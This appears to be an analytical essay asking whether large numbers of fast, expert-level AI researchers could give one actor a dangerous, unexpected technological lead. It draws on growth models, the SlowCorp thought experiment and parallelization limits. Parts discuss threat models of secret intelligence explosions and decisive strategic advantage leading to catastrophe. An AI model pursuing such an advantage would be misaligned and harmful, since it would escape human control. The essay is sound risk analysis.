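# Can speed and parallelism alone produce dangerous technological surprise?

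## The question and its terms

Technological surprise is a term from military planning for a technical development that decision makers did not expect and are not prepared for. The first Soviet atomic bomb test, in August 1949, is a standard example because it came years earlier than American intelligence had forecast. Artificial intelligence (AI) may become a new source of such surprises, because AI systems have begun to do research themselves.

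AI programs that do research could outdo human researchers in two ways. They might think better than any human, or they might think roughly as well as a good human expert but exist in enormous numbers, work very fast and forget nothing they have read. The question is whether the second advantage alone would be enough to give one company or state a technological lead that catches others unprepared and endangers them.

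*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. The participants disagreed widely about how much AI would speed up AI research, but they largely agreed that an extreme acceleration is possible, and that it could happen in secret inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside it. Most such scenarios end with machines far more capable than people. Whether the AI systems doing the research would have to be smarter than people at the start is a separate and less explored question.

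### Number, speed and recall

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists advantages that digital minds gain as computers improve, three of which matter here. Operators can copy a program together with everything it has learned, so one trained specialist can become a thousand. More computing power can speed up a chain of reasoning or run many chains side by side. Today's language models can take in several books in seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet. These advantages are called quantitative here as long as the quality of each AI researcher's thinking stays at the level of a good human expert. An advantage is qualitative if it lets an AI system have ideas or solve problems that human experts would not manage even with much more time or staff.

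*Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group, summarises a similar distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it does best at tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. Speed and number therefore fall under Bostrom's first two forms. Recall has no form of its own; Bostrom counts better memory, and memories that several minds share, among the general advantages of digital hardware and software. Recall is harder to classify because it can look like better thinking, as when a researcher who has read everything notices a connection that no specialist would. The test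 is whether human experts with enough time in the library would have found the connection too.

Speed and number are not interchangeable either. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding one fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one, unless they find a clever way to complement each other. Groups also lose time communicating. The post concludes that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at anything, except possibly where the group benefits from its members' different knowledge and approaches. But Bostrom observes that the outside world would seem very slow to a fast mind. A researcher who thinks a thousand times faster will spend most of the day waiting for the first experiment's result, whereas a thousand researchers can start a thousand experiments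 on the same morning.

In this question, "alone" means that the researchers themselves stay at human quality, though they may invent anything human experts might, including a machine that thinks better than they do. What that machine then discovers counts as evidence about better thinking, not about speed or parallelism. This restriction matters because of a distinction Bostrom draws between what a form of superintelligence can do directly and what it can do indirectly. His three forms are good at different tasks, so their direct reach differs, but each could eventually build the others, so their indirect reach is the same. A million fast researchers of human quality might eventually design a system that thinks better than they do, and if all its achievements were credited to speed and parallelism, the question would have an easy but uninformative answer.

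No existing system fits this stipulation exactly. Genewein and colleagues point out that current models are already superhuman in many respects but still lack generality, and that progress may continue to be uneven. When an AI system finds a result that people had missed, the cause may be any mixture of speed, parallelism, recall and better thinking, and we can seldom tell the proportions from the result alone.

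Definitions can also decide the question before any evidence is considered. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system about as capable as a median human on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for one that exceeds large groups of human experts at virtually everything. As a rough standard, they say an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and should need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. A single ASI may consist of millions of instances running in parallel.

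Ten thousand experts working for ten years put in 100,000 person-years. A million copies of an expert-level program, each running at ten times human speed, would put in ten million person-years in one calendar year, a hundred times as much. If research effort simply added up, the copies would together count as superintelligent, even if none of them ever had an idea that a good expert could not have had. Genewein and colleagues more or less accept this. They write that it "seems hard to argue" that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster, would not amount to ASI.

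The definition suits a study of how AI might develop once it has reached human level, but it measures performance regardless of its source. Under this definition, asking whether a superintelligence could cause a dangerous surprise may be the same as asking whether speed and number could cause one. Bostrom's collective form is also defined by performance, since it requires only that the group as a whole vastly outstrip any existing cognitive system across many general domains. The sum above also depends heavily on how progress scales with person-years, and a definition can't settle that. A hundred times the person-years might yield a hundred times the progress, or three times.

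### What counts as a surprise

When defence and intelligence specialists met for the symposium behind the National Academies' *Avoiding Technology Surprise for Tomorrow's Warfighter* (2009), they soon found that technology surprise had no standard definition. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's warning office supplied a list of four types. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a study of US Army research, keeps the list and describes surprise in general as a mismatch between what people expect and what they experience. The types, with the 2026 examples, are:

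1. A major breakthrough in science or engineering. These are rare. The example is the stealth aircraft that the United States developed in the 1970s to evade Soviet radar.
2. The revelation of a rival's secret progress, where the technology itself need not be new. British codebreakers read German Enigma messages with the help of a machine, the Bombe, whose existence Britain kept secret until the mid-1970s.
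3. Temporal surprise, in which a group advances a particular technology faster than others anticipated, as Britain did with radar.
4. A new use of available technology. Germany did not yet have its famous heavy tanks when it invaded France in 1940; its advantage lay in how it grouped and concentrated the tanks it had.

In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution paper, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) call a technological development a "strategic" surprise only if it unexpectedly overturns core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response. The people surprised must also be decision makers responsible for policy. Whether an event is a surprise therefore depends on the audience. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025 shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers,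 who had been able to follow Chinese progress in publications and patents. Warnings can fail because they come too early or reach people who are busy with something else. Langan Riekhof and Lin concede that whether a surprise is strategic depends partly on how policymakers choose to react.

Speed bears most directly on temporal surprise. People forecast when a technology will arrive, explicitly or not, by dividing the remaining work by the usual pace of work. Suppose experts agree that a device is ten years away, but one actor has quietly begun to work five times as fast as everyone else. The device arrives in two years. The forecasters were wrong only about the pace, and the actor needed no idea that they lacked. They could have corrected the date if they had known about the speed-up, so temporal surprise requires that others overlook or underrate it.

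Some causes of temporal surprise are older than AI. The 2009 symposium report mentions technology transfer, which lets a country skip steps, and the National Academies' *Considering Surprise*, from a follow-up symposium in 2010, adds deception and efficient procurement. Many participants in 2010 were somewhat reassured by the thought that big development efforts take a long time and are hard to keep secret. They thought secrecy was hard because the people doing the work come from a closely connected international university system. AI researchers would weaken both parts of that reassurance, because they might shorten the effort and would not have those university ties.

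The remaining types depend less on speed. A breakthrough usually requires a new idea, though a wide enough search may find one. Secret progress depends on concealment, which is easier to maintain for one year than for ten. New uses of old technology require inventiveness, and Langan Riekhof and Lin suspect that the greatest risks now come from unplanned applications and their long-term effects. If they are right, the speed of research matters less to the general problem of surprise than it first appears.

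### Dangerous and decisive

Discussions of AI often set the threshold for a worrying lead at what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, another post from the reading group, gives his definition as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. This threshold is very high, and it changes over time. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a technology that would have allowed someone to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today.

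Grace's post includes a dissent by Paul Christiano, who doubts that a small group could outcompete the rest of the world. He argues that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a technical advantage will still do further research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage is large enough to make up for the difference in size. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity, which he thinks is conceivable but unlikely.

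This is a good argument against domination through economic growth. It is much weaker as an argument against danger, because destroying things may take far less than ruling the world. For this reason, Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, introduces a lower threshold called a "major strategic advantage", which is a superiority in technology and other respects large enough to put human society at risk of catastrophe. Sotala's example of a catastrophe is a plan that kills hundreds of millions of people without ending in anyone's takeover. An even smaller lead can endanger a single rival. Stealth aircraft, for example, played a decisive part in the 1991 Gulf War without giving anyone command of the world. A lead is therefore dangerous if its holder could use it to do grave harm that others could not prevent, and only some dangerous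 leads are decisive.

### Four links

The claim that speed and number could produce a dangerous surprise is really a chain of four claims:

1. More research input (more researchers, or faster or better-read ones) makes progress faster.
2. Faster progress gives one actor a lead, measured as the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability.
3. The lead is unexpected.
4. The leader can use it before rivals respond.

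Each of these can fail even if the others hold. Progress may not speed up much, because even researchers who run at superhuman speed have to wait for experimental results, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge. Progress may also speed up without giving anyone a lead, if rivals have access to the same AI. Similarly, Grace argues that the instances of an AI could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still confer no strategic advantage, because different parties control them. The military historian Michael Handel, whom the 2026 National Academies study quotes, thought that, as a general rule, more than one side will develop any important weapon at about the same time.

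A technology can also surprise a country whose rival has no lead. The Soviet bomb surprised Washington four years after the United States had built its own. In Handel's own example, German scientists during the Second World War understood that strips of metal foil would confuse radar, and had tested such a weapon. Germany then stopped the work for fear that the British would hear of it and find a countermeasure. The British went ahead with theirs, and it worked against the Germans, who understood the weapon but were unprepared for it.

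A new capability has to be used outside the laboratory before it can hurt anyone. Toner and colleagues expect a lag between highly automated research inside AI companies and large effects outside them if the systems need fresh data, or slow trial and error, in each new field. Such a lag would give governments time to act. The 2009 symposium participants considered a later interval, between an adversary's first use of a technology and the target's discovery of that use. They thought that this interval determines what response is still possible, and that it was growing, above all in computer networks.

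The four links in the chain are not independent, because a very large speed-up would lengthen the lead, make more forecasts wrong and leave more time to use the technology. How much AI speeds up research therefore matters more than whether it does. If the links were independent and each had a probability of 70 percent, the whole chain would have a probability of only about 24 percent.

The evidence covers some links in the chain better than others. Economic models of research estimate how much more progress additional effort produces, which is the link from input to progress. Histories of crash programs, projects that spend far more than usual to finish sooner, can cover all four links, but there are few of them and their researchers were human. Benchmarks of self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out, measure the gain in speed for physical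 experiments. Experiments with teams of AI agents measure that gain for work on computers, and can vary the number of agents while keeping the underlying model the same. The record of AI research systems up to December 2026 shows what they have achieved, but often not whether quantity or quality was responsible.

Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will lead the two camps to agree soon. Someone who expects slow progress can point to a task that AI still does badly, such as operating a mouse and keyboard, and call it a bottleneck. Someone who expects an explosion can reply that the models just lack good tools for the task, and that getting those tools will remove the bottleneck and produce a burst of growth.

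## What happens when researchers are multiplied and sped up

Nobody has yet run a company whose researchers think fifty times faster than people, so the link between more research input and faster progress hasn't been tested directly. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) instead imagine a company whose researchers are fifty times slower than people and ask how much progress it would lose. They argue that if it would lose a great deal, a company with much faster researchers should gain a great deal.

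Their thought experiment has three AI companies, all trying to improve the algorithms behind their systems:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | all at the median of a leading AI company | like a leading AI company after rapid hiring | all on a par with the world's 100 best |
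| H100 chips (an AI chip from Nvidia) | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future, and AutomatedCorp represents such a company after AI has taken over the research. AutomatedCorp's AI researchers run fifty times faster than people, so they get fifty years of working time in one calendar year. The chips don't speed up, so in each of those working years, 10 million chips do only as much work as 200,000 chips would do in a human researcher's working year.

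Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves in its week. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar but involves a larger increase in staff, so he expects it to speed up progress at least tenfold, with a best guess of twentyfold. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed.

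The argument works only if the two steps are roughly symmetric, and Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons to doubt this. Extra staff usually help less as a company grows, which is why Greenblatt and Lifland cut SlowCorp's staff only fivefold while raising AutomatedCorp's fiftyfold. A week is also awkwardly short for people, who take a while to get started on anything. Greenblatt partly concedes this, but he thinks fifty unbroken years may likewise be worth more than fifty times as much as one year.

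A more serious objection is that research needs a balance of labour and computing power. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water harvests very little wheat, but one with a hundred times the usual amount harvests hardly more than before, because land is now the constraint. Similarly, if AI companies already spend sensibly on both researchers and chips, SlowCorp would be very short of labour, while AutomatedCorp would have more than it could use. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that the computing power behind AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the twelve years or so to 2025, and that the field is therefore unlikely to depend on one particular ratio of people to chips. I find this reply only partly convincing.

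The largest training runs grew over the same years, so the number of experiments a company could afford near the largest scale may have grown much less. Researchers also had years to adapt their methods to each new ratio.

Greenblatt and Lifland's most general reply is a story about aliens who think fifty times more slowly than people. The aliens could run the same thought experiment with SlowCorp as their normal company, and any alien who concluded that faster researchers would be useless would be wrong. Without specific evidence that the benefits of speed run out just above the human level, people should not assume they would be right to conclude the same. This argument puts the burden of proof on the sceptic, but the benefits must run out somewhere, and the gain from alien to human speed does not show how many more such speedups would help. Greenblatt and Lifland would put more trust in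 experiments that vary the amount of labour.

Some of AutomatedCorp's gain comes from having better researchers, not only from quantity. Its researchers are all as good as the world's best, even if none exceeds the human range, while NormalCorp has an ordinary mixture. Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that the AI researchers' lack of variety in thinking is no longer a serious handicap.

### A century in a decade

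In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) extend the argument from AI to technology as a whole. They think AI would more likely than not produce a century's worth of technological progress within a decade, starting soon after the total research effort of AI systems matches that of humans. As an illustration, they imagine the twentieth century happening ten times faster. The first test of an atomic bomb would then come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, while the people who had to react would think no faster than before.

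Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. The cost of running an AI system of a given ability has been falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running such systems has been growing about 2.5-fold. Together these trends would multiply the number of AI researchers of a given ability by 25 each year, which MacAskill and Moorhouse describe as growth 600 times faster than the human rate. This ratio somewhat overstates the AI advantage, because it includes each year's improvements in AI hardware and software but leaves out improvements in human researchers' tools. But the argument depends on whether total research effort would grow enough, not on the exact ratio.

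They calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade requires total research effort to grow at least 600-fold over the ten years, or about one doubling a year. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold over the decade, which yields more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate. Physical experiments and equipment would slow progress, so they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, which the projected growth still exceeds by a factor of a thousand.

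Genewein and colleagues reach a similar but vaguer conclusion. They accept that research gets harder as fields mature, but consider it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers would make a negligible difference. It is harder to say how large the difference would be, and MacAskill and Moorhouse use an equation to estimate it.

### The law of motion

The equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, and many models of AI research now borrow it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives it in a form that, with R for research effort, reads:

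pace of progress = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. Economists measure it by productivity for a whole economy; for AI, it may be how efficiently software uses computing power. The pace of progress is how much A rises per unit of time. R is research effort, usually the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant for each researcher's productivity.

The duplication parameter λ (lambda) is the power to which research effort is raised. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. When λ is below 1, doubling them less than doubles the pace, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. Economists call this "stepping on toes". The parameter β (beta) measures "fishing out", which is how much harder ideas get to find once researchers have found the easy ones. Each doubling of the technology level halves the percentage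 growth that a fixed staff can achieve if β is 1, and cuts it to an eighth if β is 3.

Suppose a company multiplies its research effort by 1,000 overnight. The technology level has not yet changed, so the pace of progress rises by a factor of 1,000^λ. That is about 178 if λ is 0.75, about 32 if λ is 0.5, and about 8 if λ is 0.3. The pace in percentage terms then falls as ideas get harder to find, the effect measured by β, unless research effort keeps growing.

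A factor of 1,000 is plausible. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of about 20 million human researchers if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems. They divide the roughly ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) that the company's chips can generate each day by the 500,000 or so that a model produces in doing a researcher's day of work. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low. For a company of NormalCorp's size, 20 million researchers would be a 5,000-fold increase, which would multiply the pace by about 71 if λ is 0.5 and by about 13 if it is 0.3.

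Jones (1995) modified an earlier model by Paul Romer, in which the economy's growth rate was proportional to the amount of research. Romer's model did not fit the historical record. As *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* recounts, the number of researchers had grown even faster than the population over the last century, but economic growth had not sped up. Jones therefore made long-run growth depend on how fast the population grows, so in his model a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain even steady exponential growth.

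*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that effective research effort had risen about twentyfold since 1930 while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate, as MacAskill and Moorhouse report. It estimated β for the whole economy at 3.1 if λ is 1, and at 2.4 if λ is 0.75. Both pairs fit the same history because the ratio of λ to β is about 0.3 in each, and little more than that ratio can be inferred from steady growth. The number of researchers and the difficulty of ideas rose together, so it is hard to separate crowding from fishing out in the data.

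This hardly matters for forecasts of ordinary growth, but it matters a great deal for a sudden thousandfold increase in researchers, because the immediate effect depends on λ alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume a value of 0.75, following Bloom and colleagues, and their 600-fold requirement depends on it. To make progress ten times faster at once, research effort has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. To hold that pace as ideas get harder to find, effort then has to grow by 40 percent a year instead of 4, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade.

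Indirect evidence about λ is mixed. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Jones and Williams suggesting that λ is above 0.5. They also cite an analysis by Ekerdt and Wu (2024), which attributes about half of the apparent crowding to a decline in researchers' average ability. The most talented people tend to go into research first, so a growing profession has to recruit less talented ones. Copies of a good AI researcher would not get worse as their number grew, which suggests a λ closer to 1.

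Johan Chu and James Evans studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers for *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021). They found that in fields that publish many papers a year, citations go disproportionately to papers that are already famous, and new work has trouble gaining wide attention. They argue that overloaded readers fall back on what they know, so publishing more papers can entrench a field's central ideas. But citations are an imperfect measure of progress, and researchers who could read everything might not need to rely on familiar work.

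Unlike the rest of the economy, AI research makes a product that can do more of the research. If better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, research effort (R) rises with efficiency (A). Ord replaces R with computing power times A, which changes the exponent on A to 1 + λ − β. When λ is larger than β, each improvement brings the next one sooner. The result is a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration on a fixed stock of hardware.

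Chan and colleagues work through an example with average estimates from three areas of AI research, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start after about 17 months. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson likewise conclude that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

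Ord points out that when A measures efficiency, the model describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the researchers become more numerous but not cleverer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares such efficiency gains to population growth among AI workers.

But the estimates behind the 17 months are shaky. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace, while in Jones's model λ can be at most 1. Chan and colleagues warn that computing power was growing quickly in the years the data cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more chips. Their condition for acceleration is a ratio of λ to β above 1. The central estimates of this ratio for the three areas lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two areas the 90 percent interval extends below 1.

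### Why speed differs from number

The law of motion has no separate term for speed. If everything in a laboratory ran fifty times faster, experiments included, a year's progress would take about a week whatever the value of λ, because the same events would happen in the same order. λ should therefore apply only to the increase in the number of researchers, since additional researchers get in each other's way. If λ is 0.3, AutomatedCorp's fiftyfold increase in staff raises the pace by a factor of 3.2, and its fiftyfold increase in speed raises it by the full fifty, for a total of about 160. Multiplying staff by speed to get 2,500 times the research effort, and then applying λ, gives only about a tenfold increase, because it treats faster researchers as if they crowded each other like additional ones.

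AutomatedCorp has no more computing power than NormalCorp, and experiments will not speed up just because researchers do, so 160 is far too high. Greenblatt's guess of 20 is already a large discount from that figure.

Amdahl's law, a formula from parallel computing, shows how such a discount arises. As *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) presents it, speeding up only a fraction p of a job by a factor of N makes the whole job 1/((1−p) + p/N) times faster. Suppose a project takes nine months of thinking and one month of waiting for experiments. Researchers who think fifty times faster finish the thinking in less than a week but still wait a month, so the project goes about 8.5 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would make it only ten times faster.

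Suppose the same project had fifty times as many researchers working at normal speed, and half of the thinking formed a chain in which each step needed the result of the last. The chain would still take four and a half months, and the experiments would still take one. Only the other four and a half months of thinking would shrink, to about three days, making the whole project 1.8 times faster. Faster researchers would also shorten the chain, which additional researchers mostly cannot do.

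Neither calculation accounts for researchers changing the project. Because thinking would take so little time, they would do more of it to choose experiments and extract information from old data, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, and the month of waiting might shrink. How far it can shrink depends on the task and on what can be learned only by experiment.

Liang applies Amdahl's law to people who direct AI agents. In Liang's model, a human has to make every decision that the agent's existing knowledge can't guide, so human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task, however good the agents become. AI researchers at the level of a good expert could make many of those decisions themselves, so humans would no longer be the bottleneck. But each phase of routine work would still depend on an insight to connect it to the next, and Liang argues that parallel work cannot compress this sequence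 of insights.

Large groups also have to keep their members informed. According to Brooks's law, named after the software engineer Fred Brooks, adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training, and the number of possible conversations rises with the square of the headcount. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. These problems would slow copies of an AI system less than they slow people, since the copies need no training and can read the whole project log at once. But someone still has to decide which copy does what and combine the results.

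### A ceiling on parallel work

In the law of motion, a low λ makes additional researchers less useful but never useless. Even at λ = 0.3, the equation implies that a company could go a thousand times faster by hiring ten billion times as many researchers. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Trammell, head of economics at the research institute Epoch AI, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds.

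Better tools could change that. With an accurate simulator of the production line, for example, engineers could test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology, a term that covers anything that helps divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. In his model, effective research effort equals the raw effort or the amount that parallelization technology can absorb, whichever is smaller. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If AI removes that shortage quickly, the limit set by parallelization technology may start to matter.

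For AI research, he identifies two sources of the limit. One is serial depth, the number of steps that must wait for earlier steps. Some of the computations in a training run need the results of previous ones, so more chips allow more runs side by side but don't make any single chain finish sooner. That requires faster chips or some other technical advance. Researchers also can't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once. A model with ten trillion one-bit parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and storing them all would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

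The other source is coordination, where Trammell worries about copies that think alike, as today's AI instances share their biases. He suggests that a hundred such copies, each as clever as Einstein, might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with one Bohr. Greenblatt and Lifland assumed that this problem would not arise. Trammell expects developers to solve it eventually, since they can alter artificial networks far more freely than anyone can alter brains. AI teams might then become more varied than human ones.

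The effect of automation depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the ceiling never binds and the standard model's conclusions hold. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still occurs, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without accelerating growth indefinitely. Historical estimates of λ and β can therefore still rule out a software intelligence explosion on fixed inputs, but they are no longer enough to show that one would occur.

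Ord finds a related limit by considering the time between one AI system and the improved successor it helps to build. Progress cannot head towards infinity in a finite time unless this interval shrinks towards zero. Chan and colleagues note that a major training run can now take three months or more, although developers can also improve a model after its main training.

At the scales under discussion, it matters enormously whether the curve is a power law or something flatter. In a footnote that credits Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse test this by replacing the power law with a logarithm, so that each tenfold increase in researchers adds the same amount to the pace. They match the curve's slope to λ = 0.75 at today's level of effort. If we ignore fishing out, ten million times the effort then raises the pace about 13-fold, compared with about 178,000-fold under the power law. The two curves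 give almost the same answer for a company that hires 10 percent more staff, the sort of change found in historical data. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that, on the logarithmic curve, their case for a century in a decade is no longer clear.

A thirteenfold pace would still be extraordinary. Trammell argues against unlimited acceleration, but he has no doubt that automated research would greatly speed up innovation in many fields. He also expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together, because AI copies are easy to train and inform. A temporal surprise requires much less acceleration than a singularity, and even a fivefold speed-up could cause such a surprise if nobody noticed the faster pace.

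Trammell observes that hardly anyone has studied how far research can be parallelised. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT train more efficiently, and measuring each group's progress over a fixed period. Researchers could then see at what size additional agents start mostly repeating each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. Because every group starts from the same point, the experiment would help separate the effect of crowding from that of ideas getting harder to find, which economists have not managed to do with a century of data.

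He also suggests checking whether most of the improvements that people have already made to NanoGPT's training work independently of one another. If they do, a large enough team could have found them all at the same time. If each works only on top of the earlier ones, a larger team would have gained little, and only faster researchers could have found them much sooner.

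## What more and faster researchers cannot replace

The law of motion treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI objects to this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. Hiring more students will not help if none of them can do a certain part of the work.

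A large, fast workforce that can do every part of the work may still stall while it waits for experiments.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

Tadepalli's model divides AI research into many tasks. People can do all of them, but AI can do only some. Capability, written α (alpha), is the share that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power, so doubling it is much like doubling the number of AI researchers.

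The tasks are complements, so extra work on one only partly makes up for too little work on another. A company that can write code a thousand times faster still has to decide which experiments are worth running. If AI can't make that decision well, the company has to wait for the people who can. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily work on one task can make up for a shortage of work on another. At σ = 0, the scarcest task limits overall progress. Once σ reaches 1, there is no fixed limit on what extra work on the other tasks can achieve. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from an existing model of AI automation.

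Suppose a company has L human researchers and an unlimited number of AI researchers. The people leave every task that AI can do and concentrate on the rest. The most research the company can then do is

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.61, the exponent 1/(1−σ) is about 2.56. If AI can do half of the tasks, the company's research capacity is at most 2^2.56, or about 6, times what its human staff could achieve alone. If AI can do 90 percent, the ceiling is 10^2.56, or about 370 times. Tadepalli also gives a formula for a limited number of AI researchers. Assuming each one does as much as one person on the tasks it can do, the formula gives the following multiples of the human staff's capacity.

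| Share of tasks AI can do | 10 AI researchers per human | 1,000 per human | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 207 | 366 |
| 99% | 11 | 958 | 134,000 |

When AI can do half of the tasks, going from ten AI researchers per human to a thousand raises capacity by only about a third. But new skills add little if there are too few AI researchers to use them. With ten per human, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90 to 99 percent adds almost no capacity. Progress also speeds up less than capacity grows, because the duplication parameter λ still applies. If λ is 0.5, multiplying capacity by 6 makes progress about 2.4 times as fast, and multiplying it by 370 makes progress about 19 times as fast.

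These ceilings depend heavily on σ. At 0.5 they would be 4 and 100 instead of 6 and 370, while at 0.83, the top of Tadepalli's range, they would be about 59 and 760,000. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) offers some evidence for a low value. (Charles Jones, who devised the law of motion, is a different economist.) It cites a study by Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor that covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found complementarity in all of them. The study's estimate for the median field corresponds to a σ of about 0.5. However, the study compared different combinations of people, and machines may combine differently.

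Benjamin Jones also suggests testing whether a field began advancing much faster when one of its important tasks became vastly easier. Inverting the matrix for one large statistical regression by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute. Economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced at anything like that rate.

If AI researchers could do everything a good human expert can, which is the assumption here, α would be 1 and the ceiling would disappear. The ceiling therefore matters most for the uneven AI systems that come before that point. It may also matter afterwards in fields with manual work, because a program can't carry samples across a laboratory without a person or a robot.

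### Why number may still be the scarcer advantage

Tadepalli mainly asks whether a software intelligence explosion is possible with a fixed number of human researchers. Greater efficiency alone can't sustain one, because the tasks left to people eventually limit the pace of progress. Greater capability alone can't either, because the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. Efficiency and capability must also each improve fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

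Tadepalli measures each by a "return", the number of times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Better software has cut the cost of running AI of a given performance by a factor of about 2.5 each year, while research staff at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these two rates gives a return of 1.07 for efficiency. Each doubling of research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep the process going.

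Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli relies on the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Judging by how task lengths are distributed in METR's tests, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work still left to people. Tadepalli credits a little under half of the growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. The resulting return is 3.45, which means that the ceiling on research capacity rises about elevenfold each time research effort doubles.

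Both estimated returns exceed 1, but the inputs are so uncertain that either true value could be below 1. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. A software intelligence explosion occurred in 49 percent of them, though Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion. The more robust finding is that efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations.

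Every copy of an AI system needs chips to run on. If the number of chips is fixed, the AI workforce grows only as fast as its members become more efficient. AI's advantage in speed and numbers may therefore be harder to increase than the range of things it can do, even though copying a program is easy and learning new skills seems hard. A company that keeps buying chips can expand its AI workforce faster, but its purchases also make its progress easier for others to notice.

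The result does not cleanly separate quantity from quality, because Tadepalli's model counts an AI system as more efficient whether it does a familiar task better or more cheaply. In the model, quantity can therefore replace quality within a single task, but not across research as a whole. Estimates of efficiency growth also differ by a factor of ten, and this input accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

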